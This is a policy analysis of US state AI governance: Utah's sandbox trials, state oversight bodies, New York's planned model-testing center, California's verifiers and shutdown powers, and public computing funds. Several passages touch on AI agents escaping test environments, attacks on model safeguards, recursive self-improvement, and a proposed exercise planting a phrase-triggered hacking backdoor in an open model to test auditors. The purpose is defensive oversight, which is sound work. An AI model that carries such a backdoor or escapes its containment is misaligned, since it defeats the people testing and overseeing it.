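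ElizaChat was also a poor test of the hardest question in the proposals. Boyd said the company had designed the app not to overlap with the work of licensed professionals. The Utah Office of AI Policy told lawmakers in its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) that apps offering general mental-health support were "not our primary concern." The office was more worried about apps that try to do a therapist's job, and no company making one was in the sandbox when the law passed.

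The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Work* credits H.B. 452 to "research and stakeholder engagement" and doesn't mention ElizaChat in that account. Utah Policy's promotional piece *Utah Paves the Way in AI Governance* calls ElizaChat a success that shows the sandbox is effective, but its only evidence is that the company used the program.

Other states wrote laws on the same subject in 2025 without an AI sandbox. Nevada, for example, banned AI systems from providing mental-health care or claiming that they can, with fines of up to $15,000. People who think chatbots do more good than harm will prefer Utah's law, and Utah's months of consultation probably helped the state find an option between a ban and doing nothing. Nobody has yet compared how users fare under the two laws.

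### What the yearly reports show

The formal way a trial could change a law is through the office's yearly reports to the Utah Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee. The legislature requires these reports to cover participation, outcomes, findings and recommended bills.

The 2024 report contained a good deal of policy but almost no evidence from trials. It listed the ElizaChat agreement as an accomplishment and based its case for the three mental-health proposals on the survey, the press reports and the consultation.

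In 2025 the office studied provenance, or how to show where an image, recording or document came from and whether someone has altered it. Staff looked at which methods work in normal use, since a screenshot removes some digital labels. Their findings informed H.B. 276, a 2026 law against deepfakes made without a person's consent, which also sets provenance requirements for online media. By January 2026 Utah had signed agreements with ElizaChat, Dentacor and Doctronic, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, and none of them makes provenance tools.

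No company was likely to apply for a sandbox trial on deepfakes. Critics of sandboxes point out that companies apply when a rule gets in their way. Makers of deepfakes faced too few rules to need a waiver, and a company can label genuine images without one. Many of the problems that people want AI laws to solve similarly involve no rule that companies would want waived.

Boyd presented the 2025 report on September 16, 2025, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes, Business and Labor Interim Committee* (2025). The committee recommended 19 bills from its work that year, but the Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *2025 Interim Report* (2025) lists the AI report among the items that led to no committee bill. Lawmakers did not necessarily ignore it, because individual legislators can still sponsor their own bills. One of the 19 bills did concern AI, but it gave the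 state's consumer protection division the job of regulating generative AI.

The 2026 report was the office's first chance to study a topic in which trials were already running. Its agenda covers health care, legal responsibility when AI contributes to harm, and AI agents. On health care, the office is working out which existing rules apply to AI, where providers can't tell whether a rule applies, and which gaps the state could close with a written interpretation instead of a new law. The draft law on clinical AI that the office and Representative Shallenberger posted in late November could therefore become the first Utah law shaped by a trial.

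### Older sandboxes

Sandboxes for legal and financial services have longer records than AI sandboxes. They did not test today's AI, so their results are only a rough guide, but they show what a state or regulator usually measures.

The Utah Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020. It relaxed rules that normally stop people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms or giving legal advice, and in return the participating companies reported regularly on their work. The program recorded fewer than one complaint of harm for every thousand services. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but customers can only complain about mistakes they notice, and someone whose adviser overlooked a $5,000 claim may never learn it existed.

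The court later narrowed the program to companies that could show they would reach people who struggle to get legal help, and participation fell from roughly forty companies to about a dozen. Complaint counts had stayed low, so they don't explain that decision, and they couldn't have settled the question before the court, which was whom the program should serve. In January 2026 a committee was still drafting an interim report for the court on regulatory reform, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). The committee invited Boyd's staff to explain how they supervise AI companies, and members thought any future rules on AI in legal services would benefit from people with technical training.

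Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has run a sandbox for financial technology since 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that companies raised 15 percent more capital after entering than companies that did not enter, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. The regulator may have picked companies that investors would have funded anyway, but the results held up when the paper compared earlier entrants with companies admitted later, and participants with similar firms that never took part.

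This is careful work, but the researchers studied money and did not measure whether the products harmed customers or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterward. If anything, the result supports the critics who say that sandboxes mainly serve companies. It also raises a problem for Utah, where the law states that admission to the sandbox is not an endorsement. The researchers think that entry helped companies partly because it gave investors information about them, so customers may treat it as a seal of approval too.

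Arizona opened the first state sandbox for financial technology in 2018 and admitted only about ten companies in its early years. The number of participants shows how many companies wanted to enter, but not whether customers were better or worse off. With so few companies, even a good study of customers would provide little evidence about the industry.

### Companies that don't volunteer

A sandbox provides evidence only about the companies in it, and they are not a random sample. A company that expects its product to look bad has little reason to invite officials to examine it. The state then reduces risk further by rejecting weak applicants. Boyd's staff told the court's committee that before admitting companies, they put significant effort into vetting them and building working relationships. Vetting is a sensible way to protect users, but it makes the trials less representative.

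A sandbox trial can greatly understate risk if careful companies are more likely to apply. Suppose, for illustration, that careful companies' chatbots give dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and careless companies' chatbots in 10, and that each group handles half of all conversations. If only the careful companies apply, the trial will find a rate of 1 in 1,000, while the public faces a rate of 5.5 in 1,000. A legislature that relaxed the rule for everyone because of the trial would be relying on a figure more than five times too low. Participants may also behave better while the state is watching, which would lower the trial's figure further.

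Utah's mental-health work illustrates the gap. The 2024 year-end report cited a suicide that people had linked to Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Such services reach far more people than a cautious Utah start-up working with school districts. Lawmakers have tried to address them through ordinary legal duties. The Utah Legislature's *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (2026), as introduced, would require companies to adopt safety protocols, have them independently evaluated, and publish the results.

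Supporters of sandboxes answer that the companies that apply are not always the safe ones, because companies apply when their product conflicts with a rule that protects somebody. An AI that renews prescriptions or diagnoses acne carries risk, and Utah's medical board objected to the Doctronic pilot for that reason. Supporters add that the office also studies products outside the sandbox, as it did for H.B. 452, so the trials don't have to supply all of its evidence. Companies outside the sandbox still have to obey the ordinary rules, so testing one company's product doesn't expose anyone to another's.

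I think these answers justify running trials, but not relaxing a rule for a whole industry based on one trial. If a company that volunteered, passed the state's vetting and knew that officials were watching can't do something safely, others probably can't either, so a bad result is a strong reason to keep a rule. A good result shows only that such a company can do it under the trial's conditions, so a law based on that result should keep those conditions. For instance, if an AI did well while doctors checked its work, the trial supports a law that lets companies use it with doctors checking.

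### Evidence that would settle the question

The easiest improvement would be for the office to write down, before each trial, which rule the trial might change and what results would lead it to recommend keeping, loosening or tightening that rule. It could then compare the results with those criteria in its yearly report. At present, the office can truthfully say that a trial informed its thinking, but outsiders cannot tell whether its recommendation would have been different without the trial.

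To find out whether the laws themselves are better, researchers have to measure what happens to people after the laws take effect. Utah surveyed therapists in 2024, before H.B. 452, and could repeat the same questions there and in Nevada. Because use of chatbots has grown, a useful comparison would be the share of therapists reporting harm among those whose clients use chatbots. A lower share in Utah wouldn't prove that its law works, since the states differ in other ways, but a much higher share would be hard for the law's defenders to explain. Neither result would be much evidence about sandboxes, because a sandbox contributed so little to H.B. 452.

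Clinical AI is a better subject for that test, but Utah could spoil the test by legislating too soon. The draft law counts a review as meaningful only if it happens before the AI's output reaches the patient, while the second phase of the Doctronic pilot is supposed to show what happens when review comes afterward. If the 2027 legislature makes prior review a general requirement before that phase ends, it will have decided the question without the pilot's results. It could instead require prior review for now and set a date to reconsider once it has those results. Lawmakers have to return to the subject anyway, because the sandbox act is due to expire in July 2027.

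## Whether states can judge advanced AI for themselves

Utah's AI office can stop a prescription trial, but it has no agreement with the companies that make the frontier models behind many of the tested products. To judge one of those models, a state needs access to it and people who can design hard tests. New York and California have gone furthest in building this capacity, mostly since September 2026, though much of what their governors have described doesn't exist yet.

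### Offices that advise and supervise

Utah has run its AI office under the 2024 act for more than two years. The director, Zach Boyd, is a mathematician, and he brings in doctors, universities and hospital groups to judge products that his small staff can't. The act gives the office no power to demand anything from a company that hasn't applied for legal relief. So when legislators asked Boyd about extinction risk in September, he could suggest a reporting law but couldn't tell them what companies had not disclosed.

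The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has less authority. It was created by the same 2025 act that set up the state's sandbox, and its seven members are appointed by the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House. The council can study, report and recommend, but it can't issue binding rules or overrule a state agency. Davis Polk (2025) lists ensuring that AI systems are ethical and serve the public interest among the council's tasks, but the council can't ensure this through advice alone.

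The Texas attorney general alone enforces the act, apart from some sanctions by licensing agencies. The attorney general can demand a description of an AI system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, its performance figures, its known limitations and how the company monitors it after release. Most of these descriptions need only be "high-level," so a developer could comply without giving a technical expert much to examine. A company that breaks the law gets 60 days to fix the problem. After that, penalties start at $10,000 and reach $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

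A bad test result would rarely support a lawsuit in Texas, because the legislature narrowed the bill to intentional acts. Even if scientists found that a chatbot could talk vulnerable users into hurting themselves, the developer would have broken the Texas act only if it had intended that.

New York is building something closer to a supervisor. The RAISE Act placed an oversight office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services. The department can make and enforce rules for certain AI developers, though its powers are narrower than the bill's sponsors wanted (New York Law Journal, 2025). Its staff know how to read a company's account of its own risks skeptically because the department already supervises banks and insurers, but a model's ability to help someone build a weapon is much harder to measure than a bank's capital.

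DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, whom Hochul introduced as deputy director in September 2026, nine months after she signed the law. Spangler described him as a technology lawyer who ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and who teaches the subject at Fordham. That background suits him to check whether a developer has filed what the state requires, but not to judge whether the filing is true. DIGIT will probably also have other work, since National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) described an office for the state's digital technology laws in general.

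The office will at least receive information from companies. In November it opened a registration portal for large frontier developers, who must register by January 1, 2027. From then on, they must publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will find and control severe risks. They must also file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's frontier law, Senate Bill 53, generally allows 15 days for incident reports.

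### Attorneys general

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own AI unit in November 2026, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, heads the unit. According to StateScoop, it will also enforce laws on chatbots that encounter suicidal users, chatbot features that could harm children, and intimate images made or altered with AI. It will lend technical expertise to other investigations as well. Neither StateScoop's article nor Spangler's on DIGIT includes a budget, so it is hard to know how many technical people either body can afford.

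James can sue a large developer that fails to make a required report or makes a false statement. Government Technology put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which the New York Law Journal rightly called modest. California's law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that amount.

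The ban on false statements could matter more than the size of the fine, because it gives test results some legal use. If a developer published a safety framework claiming that its filters reliably stop requests for help with biological weapons, and state scientists got past those filters in an afternoon, New York would have the beginnings of a case. Lawyers would still argue over whether the claim was false or merely optimistic. A developer that honestly described a dangerous model would not have broken this rule.

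James can also get information without a company's cooperation. In September her office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The state may be most likely to learn of a worrying test result from an employee who has seen it, since such results usually concern models that outsiders can't use.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces Senate Bill 53, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can violate the law by departing from its own published framework. This makes the power useful, because proving that a company broke a written promise is easier than proving that its model is unsafe. Bonta has also been building up an AI oversight program in his office. As in New York, it is a legal operation, and it would need outside testing to find a departure that the company had hidden.

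| Body | Legal basis | Staff | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah AI policy office | 2024 act, due to expire in July 2027 | Small staff with outside evaluators | Products in its sandbox | End a company's trial, advise lawmakers |
| Texas AI Council | 2025 act, in force since January 2026 | Seven appointed members | What others choose to share | Advise |
| Texas attorney general | Same act | Existing enforcement lawyers | Mostly high-level descriptions, on demand | Sue over intentional harms |
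| New York's DIGIT | RAISE Act, enforceable from January 2027 | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, quarterly risk assessments | Make rules, report yearly |
| New York attorney general's ASSET unit | RAISE Act and other state laws | New unit under a former special counsel | Company filings, whistleblowers, evidence from investigations | Sue over missing or false reports |
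| California attorney general | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Program under construction | Frameworks, whistleblowers, evidence from investigations | Sue, including over broken frameworks |

None of these bodies has scientists whose main job is to test frontier models, and none has a standing right to use a model before its release. New York uses a university center to address the lack of scientists.

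### New York's testing center

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research began as a research project. When Governor Hochul announced it in January 2026, SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) described a hub at Binghamton that would study the safety, security and transparency of AI. A group of donors led by Tom Secunda gave $30 million, and SUNY contributed $25 million, which it called a research capital investment. Capital money normally pays for buildings and equipment, so less of it would go to salaries.

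By November the center had become a statewide network with a much harder job. Hochul said its scientists would "independently test and analyze the world's most powerful AI systems," according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). The center's own page, Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, lists its main focus as new safety techniques, recruiting researchers, and partnering with Empire AI and other campuses, but doesn't mention evaluating companies' models. The page may be out of date, but the testing program looks like a recent addition to a center that the state designed for research.

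*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that more than 80 scientists are to take part while staying at their home institutions. If each of 80 professors gave the center one day a week, it would have the equivalent of only 16 full-time researchers, and some of those would be working on medicine or infrastructure, which are also part of its program. In January, SUNY promised an immediate national search for leaders. Ten months later, the center had two interim co-directors, both prominent computer scientists with other full-time jobs: Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia.

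The center plans to recruit people who study the mathematical limits of AI, ways to prove that a system behaves as specified, systems that act on their own, hardware security, the inner workings of models, and biosecurity. Morrisett gave Hell Gate two examples of research closer to what a regulator needs. One is preventing AI agents from escaping the sealed computer environments in which companies test them. The other is working out how to evaluate the safeguards that companies put on their models.

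The work on safeguards could start right away, because anyone can attack a released product, but it takes many attempts to learn much. If testers tried 3,000 times to get a dangerous answer and failed every time, the safeguards' true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. That figure assumes that attackers behave like the testers, but real attackers build on what works and need to succeed only once. With access to Empire AI's computers, the center's scientists can use other models to generate thousands of attacks.

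The more important question for catastrophic risk is what a model could do without its safeguards. The center can answer this fully only if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because scientists can then download the model, remove its safety training and run it on their own machines without anyone's permission. The leading American companies generally don't publish the weights of their strongest models.

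The center's named funders don't include an AI developer, but it is less independent of New York's plans to grow through AI. Empire AI, which controls the center's main computing resource, lists the center's leading donor, Secunda, as chair of its board. Wing, one of the center's co-directors, is also on the board, along with a technology executive and Howard Morgan of the investment firm B Capital. These ties don't give any developer influence over the results. But the people behind a report that embarrassed the industry would also be working to make New York a hub for it, so written rules on publication would help.

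Nobody should expect results yet. Hell Gate reported in November that the center was due to start by the new year.

### Whether companies must let the testers in

When Hochul announced the testing program, she argued that too much was at stake to trust what AI developers say about themselves, News 12 reported. But under the RAISE Act, most of what the state gets from a company is the company's own account of itself. The duties that take effect in January cover frameworks, transparency information, risk assessments and incident reports. They don't require developers to give state scientists an unreleased model, a version with the filters off, or the raw results of internal tests.

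The center will help assess the frameworks and work with DIGIT at the state's request. A good scientist can learn something from a framework alone. If a company promises to stop deployment once a model can give serious help with a biological weapon, the scientist can ask how the company would know, how often it tests, and whether it tests with the safeguards off. An incoherent answer would suggest a problem. But reading even a sensible framework won't show whether the company runs its tests carefully.

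The center could buy the same access as any customer if it has no legal right to more. But companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get dangerous output, so a company could suspend the scientists' accounts for testing its models. A promise from developers not to do this would ask little of them and would help the center more than another large gift.

The other route is a voluntary agreement, like those OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 to let the US government's AI institute test models before release. New York could ask for the same. A company might agree because it wants a good relationship with a large state, or because a clean result from a public university would reassure customers. It might also refuse, arguing that the federal government already tests its models and that every additional copy is a security risk. The security argument is serious because anyone who stole a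 frontier model from a university network would have it permanently, and 80 scientists on many campuses are harder to protect than one laboratory. The center could reduce the risk by sending its staff to the company's premises, though the company would then have more control over what they see.

A company can also end a voluntary arrangement after a bad report. Hochul said in November that she would soon propose further additions to New York's AI safety laws. Requiring companies to admit state testers would help the center more than anything in its current plans, but the announcement of the center did not include such a requirement.

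### California's verifiers and its emergency shutoff

California chose to certify private verifiers rather than build its own testing staff. Senate Bill 813, a September 2026 law by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up the certification system. On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered officials to speed up this system and explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. On September 23 he named four advisers: Alondra Nelson, Gillian Hadfield, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader who was the first White House chief digital officer. The proposals they were to consider included placing independent examiners inside frontier companies to check safety frameworks and assess the companies' own tests.

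The recommendations came out two months later, on November 18. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the state, rather than the companies, would set minimum standards. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and show that their containment measures work. The state could order a dangerous model shut down and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

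These are the most ambitious proposals from any state, and they would close the gap that New York's center leaves open. An examiner working inside the company can see a model before release and compare the company's published framework with what its staff do. Thomas Woodside, a cofounder of the Secure AI Project, praised the report for making such embedded evaluators mandatory. Newsom's office compiled the reactions that include his comment, so praise is to be expected, but several contributors also said that work remained to be done. Charlie Bullock noted that for incident reporting "a lot depends" on the detailed wording of the law.

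California now decides which companies face its strictest duties partly by revenue, so a laboratory that spent billions on training and sold nothing would escape them, even if it had the most dangerous model. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, supported the report's proposal that heavy spending on research should be enough to bring a company under the law. It also agreed that the verifiers' first priority should be watching for recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to design better AI. That would be the hardest item on the list to check from outside, because a company could do it for months without releasing anything, and a state with no one inside the company would have only the company's statements to rely on.

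Headlines such as LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) focused on the emergency shutoff. "Kill switch" can mean the technical ability to shut a system down or the legal authority to order a company to do so. Newsom's office described the first in September, as a shutoff that companies would have to develop. A bill in Congress by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would similarly require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down a system. The November report recommends the legal authority. A state needs both, because an order is useless if the company can't carry it out, and a company with a working switch may not want to use it.

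A state would also have to know when to order a shutdown. Under New York's law, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. If a model started attacking outside computers on a Friday night and the company took two days to decide what had happened, it could lawfully wait until Wednesday night to tell the state. By then an emergency order might be pointless. To use its shutdown authority in time, a state would need much faster reporting of the worst incidents and officials who can judge a technical claim within hours. Even then, an order could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

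| | In place on December 5, 2026 | Announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| New York: company reporting | RAISE Act enacted, registration open | Duties enforceable from January 2027; further laws promised |
| New York: state testing | Interim co-directors, funding commitments | Tests of frontier models; permanent leaders |
| New York: access to unreleased models | No legal right | Nothing specific announced |
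| California: independent verification | SB 813 signed | Mandatory testing at every stage; examiners inside companies |
| California: minimum standards | Companies write their own frameworks | State-written standards |
| California: emergency shutoff | No authority | Power to order a shutdown; cap on self-improvement |

Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority once he takes office in January. AVERI wants California to move faster, through a special session or existing powers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, expects arguments over cost, timing and the division of power between the states and Washington.

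### How the states compare with national institutes

Two national bodies already do the work that New York wants to do. Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million from the government, about $125 million at the time, and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was called the AI Safety Institute in 2024, when Congress set aside up to $10 million for it.

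New York's $55 million is less than half of Britain's starting sum. Spread over five years, it would come to $11 million a year, about the same as the federal institute's 2024 allowance, so a single state can plausibly match what Washington was spending then. A discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for the federal center, roughly nine times New York's rate, and would override some state AI laws. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

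The national bodies' bigger advantage is access. Both have tested models from leading American companies before release, and both can work with intelligence agencies and government weapons scientists. Testing whether a model can help with a nuclear or biological weapon requires people who know which information is dangerous. Much of that knowledge is classified, and a state university will rarely have it. New York's center would do better to focus on areas where unclassified expertise is enough, such as agents that break out of test environments, attacks on safeguards, and the harms that consumers report to the attorney general.

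A state program can also fill in if a federal one stalls. National institutes depend on national politics, but a state center with its own donors and computers would survive a change of policy in Washington. That is a reason to have more than one examiner, even if the second is weaker, but not to have one in every state. Fifty testing centers would compete for the same few hundred people and send developers fifty sets of questions.

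### Whether states can hire and keep the experts

Critics of state testing argue that governments can't compete for the people who understand frontier models. AI companies pay far more than any civil service scale allows, and they also offer access to their models, which many researchers value as much as the money. New York's record gives the critics some support, since DIGIT made one full-time hire in nine months. NASCIO's survey found staff shortages even among officials who mostly oversee ordinary government software.

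If New York spent the $30 million in gifts on a testing staff over five years, and a strong researcher cost $300,000 a year with benefits and support, it could hire only 20 people. Many of them could probably earn several times as much at a company. The state has also promised operating support, which would pay for more staff.

States can get around the problem by working with university professors, who have already accepted lower pay in exchange for tenure, students and the freedom to choose their questions. New York can use the expertise of Morrisett's colleagues without hiring them away from Cornell, but it has to give them computing power, money for students and a reason to work on safety. California's approach is to let private verifiers recruit at market rates and charge for their services. Utah has done a modest version of both with its outside evaluators of medical tools.

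Both replies have drawbacks. Academic freedom means that the state can't order a professor to spend a month attacking a new model. Universities reward original papers, so professors have less reason to test the same filter repeatedly. A paper can take a year to appear, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model. Professors may also consult for AI companies or want research grants from them. Students trained at the center will get attractive offers from the companies they learned to examine, so part of New York's money will prepare people for industry. That still has some value, since companies also need employees who care about safety.

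Private verifiers can keep pace with the AI industry, but their income comes from it unless the state arranges otherwise. If companies choose and pay their verifiers, one that finds too many problems may lose customers to one that finds fewer. Accounting firms have long faced the same temptation to overlook problems. The state could reduce it by assigning verifiers to companies and collecting the fees itself. Bullock called it encouraging that Newsom's report left the legislature to decide how verifiers are chosen and paid. But both decisions are crucial to the verifiers' independence, and the companies will lobby legislators as they make them.

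Even when a state outsources testing, only public employees can decide which tests it needs, notice when a verifier's method is weak, and turn a finding into an order or a lawsuit. Officials who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one will end up trusting whichever report is better written. This work needs fairly few people. Five or six senior scientists at DIGIT, with the standing to argue with a developer's research chief, would probably do more for New York than another 40 affiliated professors. A state could borrow such scientists from universities for two-year terms, which suits people who don't want a career in government.

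The objection about hiring is right about civil servants but much weaker about a network of outsiders supervised by competent public staff. New York has announced such a network, but DIGIT's core staff so far consists of a compliance lawyer. California has chosen its outsiders but hasn't yet said who will supervise them.

### A test that changes what a company does

A federal case gives an idea of what success would look like. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws that the company had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over the computer session the agent was working in and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

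A state could meet the same standard by publishing a test that led a developer to repair a safeguard, delay a release or correct a claim in its safety framework. Publication would let other scientists check the method, and public scrutiny would make it harder for the company to promise a repair and then neglect it. The state should wait to publish security flaws until the company has fixed them. A company's announcement that it "worked with" a state center would be much weaker evidence. So would a report that found nothing wrong, unless the testers had shown that they could find existing problems.

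Even before any company gives it permission to examine a model, New York's center could test whether its scientists can find hidden faults. One group could take a model with published weights and train a fault into it, such as a willingness to help with hacking whenever a request contains a certain phrase. A second group, told only that there might be a fault, would look for it. If the second group usually failed, the state would know that finding no fault in a commercial model meant little. If it usually succeeded, developers would find it harder to justify keeping their models from such a team.

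Another early sign will be whether DIGIT's first required annual report on the safety of frontier models contains its own findings or repeats what the developers filed. A signed agreement that gave the center access to a model before release, and a right to publish that the company couldn't veto, would be a better sign than another increase in the number of scientists. In California, the equivalent would be a certified verifier that failed a large company and still had work the following year.

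## Who gets the public money

The scientists who are to test AI models for New York will use Empire AI's computers, which they will share with researchers in medicine, climate science and manufacturing.

Most of the public money for AI goes to industry. Georgia, Virginia and Texas each give up $1 billion or more a year in taxes that data centers would otherwise owe. New York has committed up to $340 million over several years to Empire AI. Less goes to safety work, and outsiders can't tell how much because the programs don't publish the amount.

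### Why universities lack computing power

AI research runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Empire AI's second machine, Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 GPUs, which works out to about $139,000 per GPU, including storage, other processors and software. A professor with a $500,000 grant could buy three at that price and would have little left to pay students. The largest AI companies run clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

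Empire AI's *Who We Are* says that such computing is "prohibitively expensive" for academics and that large technology companies are cornering the market. Empire AI has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports it. California's 2025 frontier law, Senate Bill 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Beta chip can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. All 288 together would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶, even running nonstop at top speed.

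Safety researchers often need to run a model that large, though they rarely need to train one. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and a Beta chip holds a little under 190. Loading one copy therefore takes at least six chips, twice as many as the professor could buy.

### Empire AI in New York

Empire AI pools the computing demand of ten institutions. The founders were New York's state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Flatiron Institute, a research center in Manhattan. Mount Sinai's medical school, the University of Rochester and the Rochester Institute of Technology joined later.

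The project has more than $500 million in public and private funding, according to the Central New York Business Journal. If the state pays the full $340 million, it will cover roughly two-thirds of that. The state's share is capital funding, so little of it is likely to pay the people who help researchers use the machines. One state budget added $90 million of that share to increase computing power, give SUNY's researchers more access and help bring in the three new members.

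The project has three stages, all at the University at Buffalo:

- **Alpha** started in October 2024 with a gift from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. It has supported more than 130 projects.
- **Beta** started in 2026. It can do 11 times as much training as Alpha and 40 times as much inference, which means running a model that someone has already trained.
- **Gamma**, the permanent center, should be finished by the end of 2027. Empire AI had earlier announced that it was on schedule for 2026.

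The jump in inference helps safety researchers in particular, because testing a model mostly means running it many times.

More than 300 projects are already queued for Beta. If they all ran at once and shared the machine equally, each would get less than one chip, so they have to take turns. If each project used 24 chips for two weeks, twelve could run at a time, and clearing the queue would take about a year. Whoever sets the order therefore decides which projects New York's money supports first. A long queue for subsidized computing doesn't prove that every project in it is worthwhile.

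*Who We Are* doesn't explain who sets that order, whether each member has a quota, or whether the state can reserve time. It also doesn't state a share for safety research. It names health, climate, infrastructure and advanced manufacturing as fields, and adds that researchers can explore the "challenges presented by AI itself." Another stated aim is a new sector of AI-powered businesses. The Binghamton center's testers will need a lot of time on these machines, and they could wait months for it unless Empire AI gives them priority.

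### CalCompute in California

California has a law for a public computing project, but the project does not exist yet. The idea first appeared in SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A summary of that bill on the legislation-tracking site LegiPlex describes a consortium that would design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by January 1, 2026. SB 53 revived the plan and moved the deadline to January 1, 2027.

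The text of the law, which CounselStack reproduces, sets up a 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency. The agency's secretary would choose eight members, four from research institutions and four experts in technology. Legislative leaders would choose three representatives of labor organizations and three of public interest groups. The consortium's report has to cover:

- the computing that California already has;
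- the cost of CalCompute and possible sources of money;
- who would govern it;
- how it would decide which users and projects to support;
- the state's technology workforce;
- any partnerships with companies;
- how it could make use of existing public employees.

The state would fully own and host the platform, within the University of California if possible, so it could not simply pay a cloud company for credits. New York could also copy the requirement to describe how projects would be chosen, which would make the rules public before the machine exists.

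All of this takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and the legislature has not. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that the state dropped CalCompute from its budget during the May review, but that the same year's budget included $560,000 to help procurement staff with purchases of generative AI and other modernization.

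The official seats were also empty as of December 29, 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Legislative Appointments* (2026). The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says appointments have to wait for an appropriation.

Volunteers have stepped in through an independent group now called the 2026 CalCompute Consortium. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the group had the connections to form a consortium itself and that the agency "gave us their blessing." The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and people from Empire AI. In an appeal to donors on the funding site Manifund, CalCompute described itself as a coalition and not a government agency. It asked for about $13,700, of which $3,700 would pay for language models to help with research and writing and $10,000 would rent computing.

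The volunteers planned to finish studying costs in September, governance in October and the workforce in December, and Romo still expects to deliver by January 1, so a report will probably arrive on time. It won't have the standing that the law intended, because the legislature's six appointees, including the three from labor, would have had a say in who gets to use the machine. California's list of required reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows the due date but no filing. Since the section never took effect, the agency arguably doesn't owe the legislature a report.

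The Government Operations Agency proposed a new purpose for CalCompute in its November 16, 2026 report on AI safety legislation. It recommended a publicly owned computing resource that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safeguards and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organizations would fund it.

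This would give safety testing an income that doesn't depend on a yearly budget fight, and a company couldn't withdraw it after a bad result. But at a 10 percent surcharge, developers would have to pay $400 million in verification fees to fund one machine at Beta's price. Fees on that scale are unlikely while verification is voluntary, so CalCompute would probably need ordinary state money to start. Romo supports testing but calls it "such a small aspect" of what the consortium wants, which is for communities to have a say over a technology that private companies control.

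### Hubs, grants and training deals

Other states have spent smaller sums, usually with a company or university as partner.

New Jersey opened an AI hub near Princeton in 2025 with Princeton University, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave. The partners expected to put in more than $72 million, including up to $25 million from the state's economic development authority. A 2024 law had already set aside up to $500 million in tax credits for AI companies and data centers that invest at least $100 million and create at least 100 jobs. Companies don't have to do anything about the safety of their models to earn the credits.

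Massachusetts focused more on shared research. A 2024 economic development law authorized the state to borrow $100 million for AI, though that doesn't mean the state has spent the money. In 2025 the state announced a $31 million grant for AI computing at a center in Holyoke that serves Harvard, MIT, the University of Massachusetts and other universities. The partners expected the total to reach about $120 million over five years. The project is the closest equivalent to Empire AI, but the universities pay a larger share of the cost.

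Oregon agreed in 2025 to spend $10 million on AI education in partnership with Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI. California made agreements the same year with Google, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM, which offered training and software to schools and colleges at no cost to the state.

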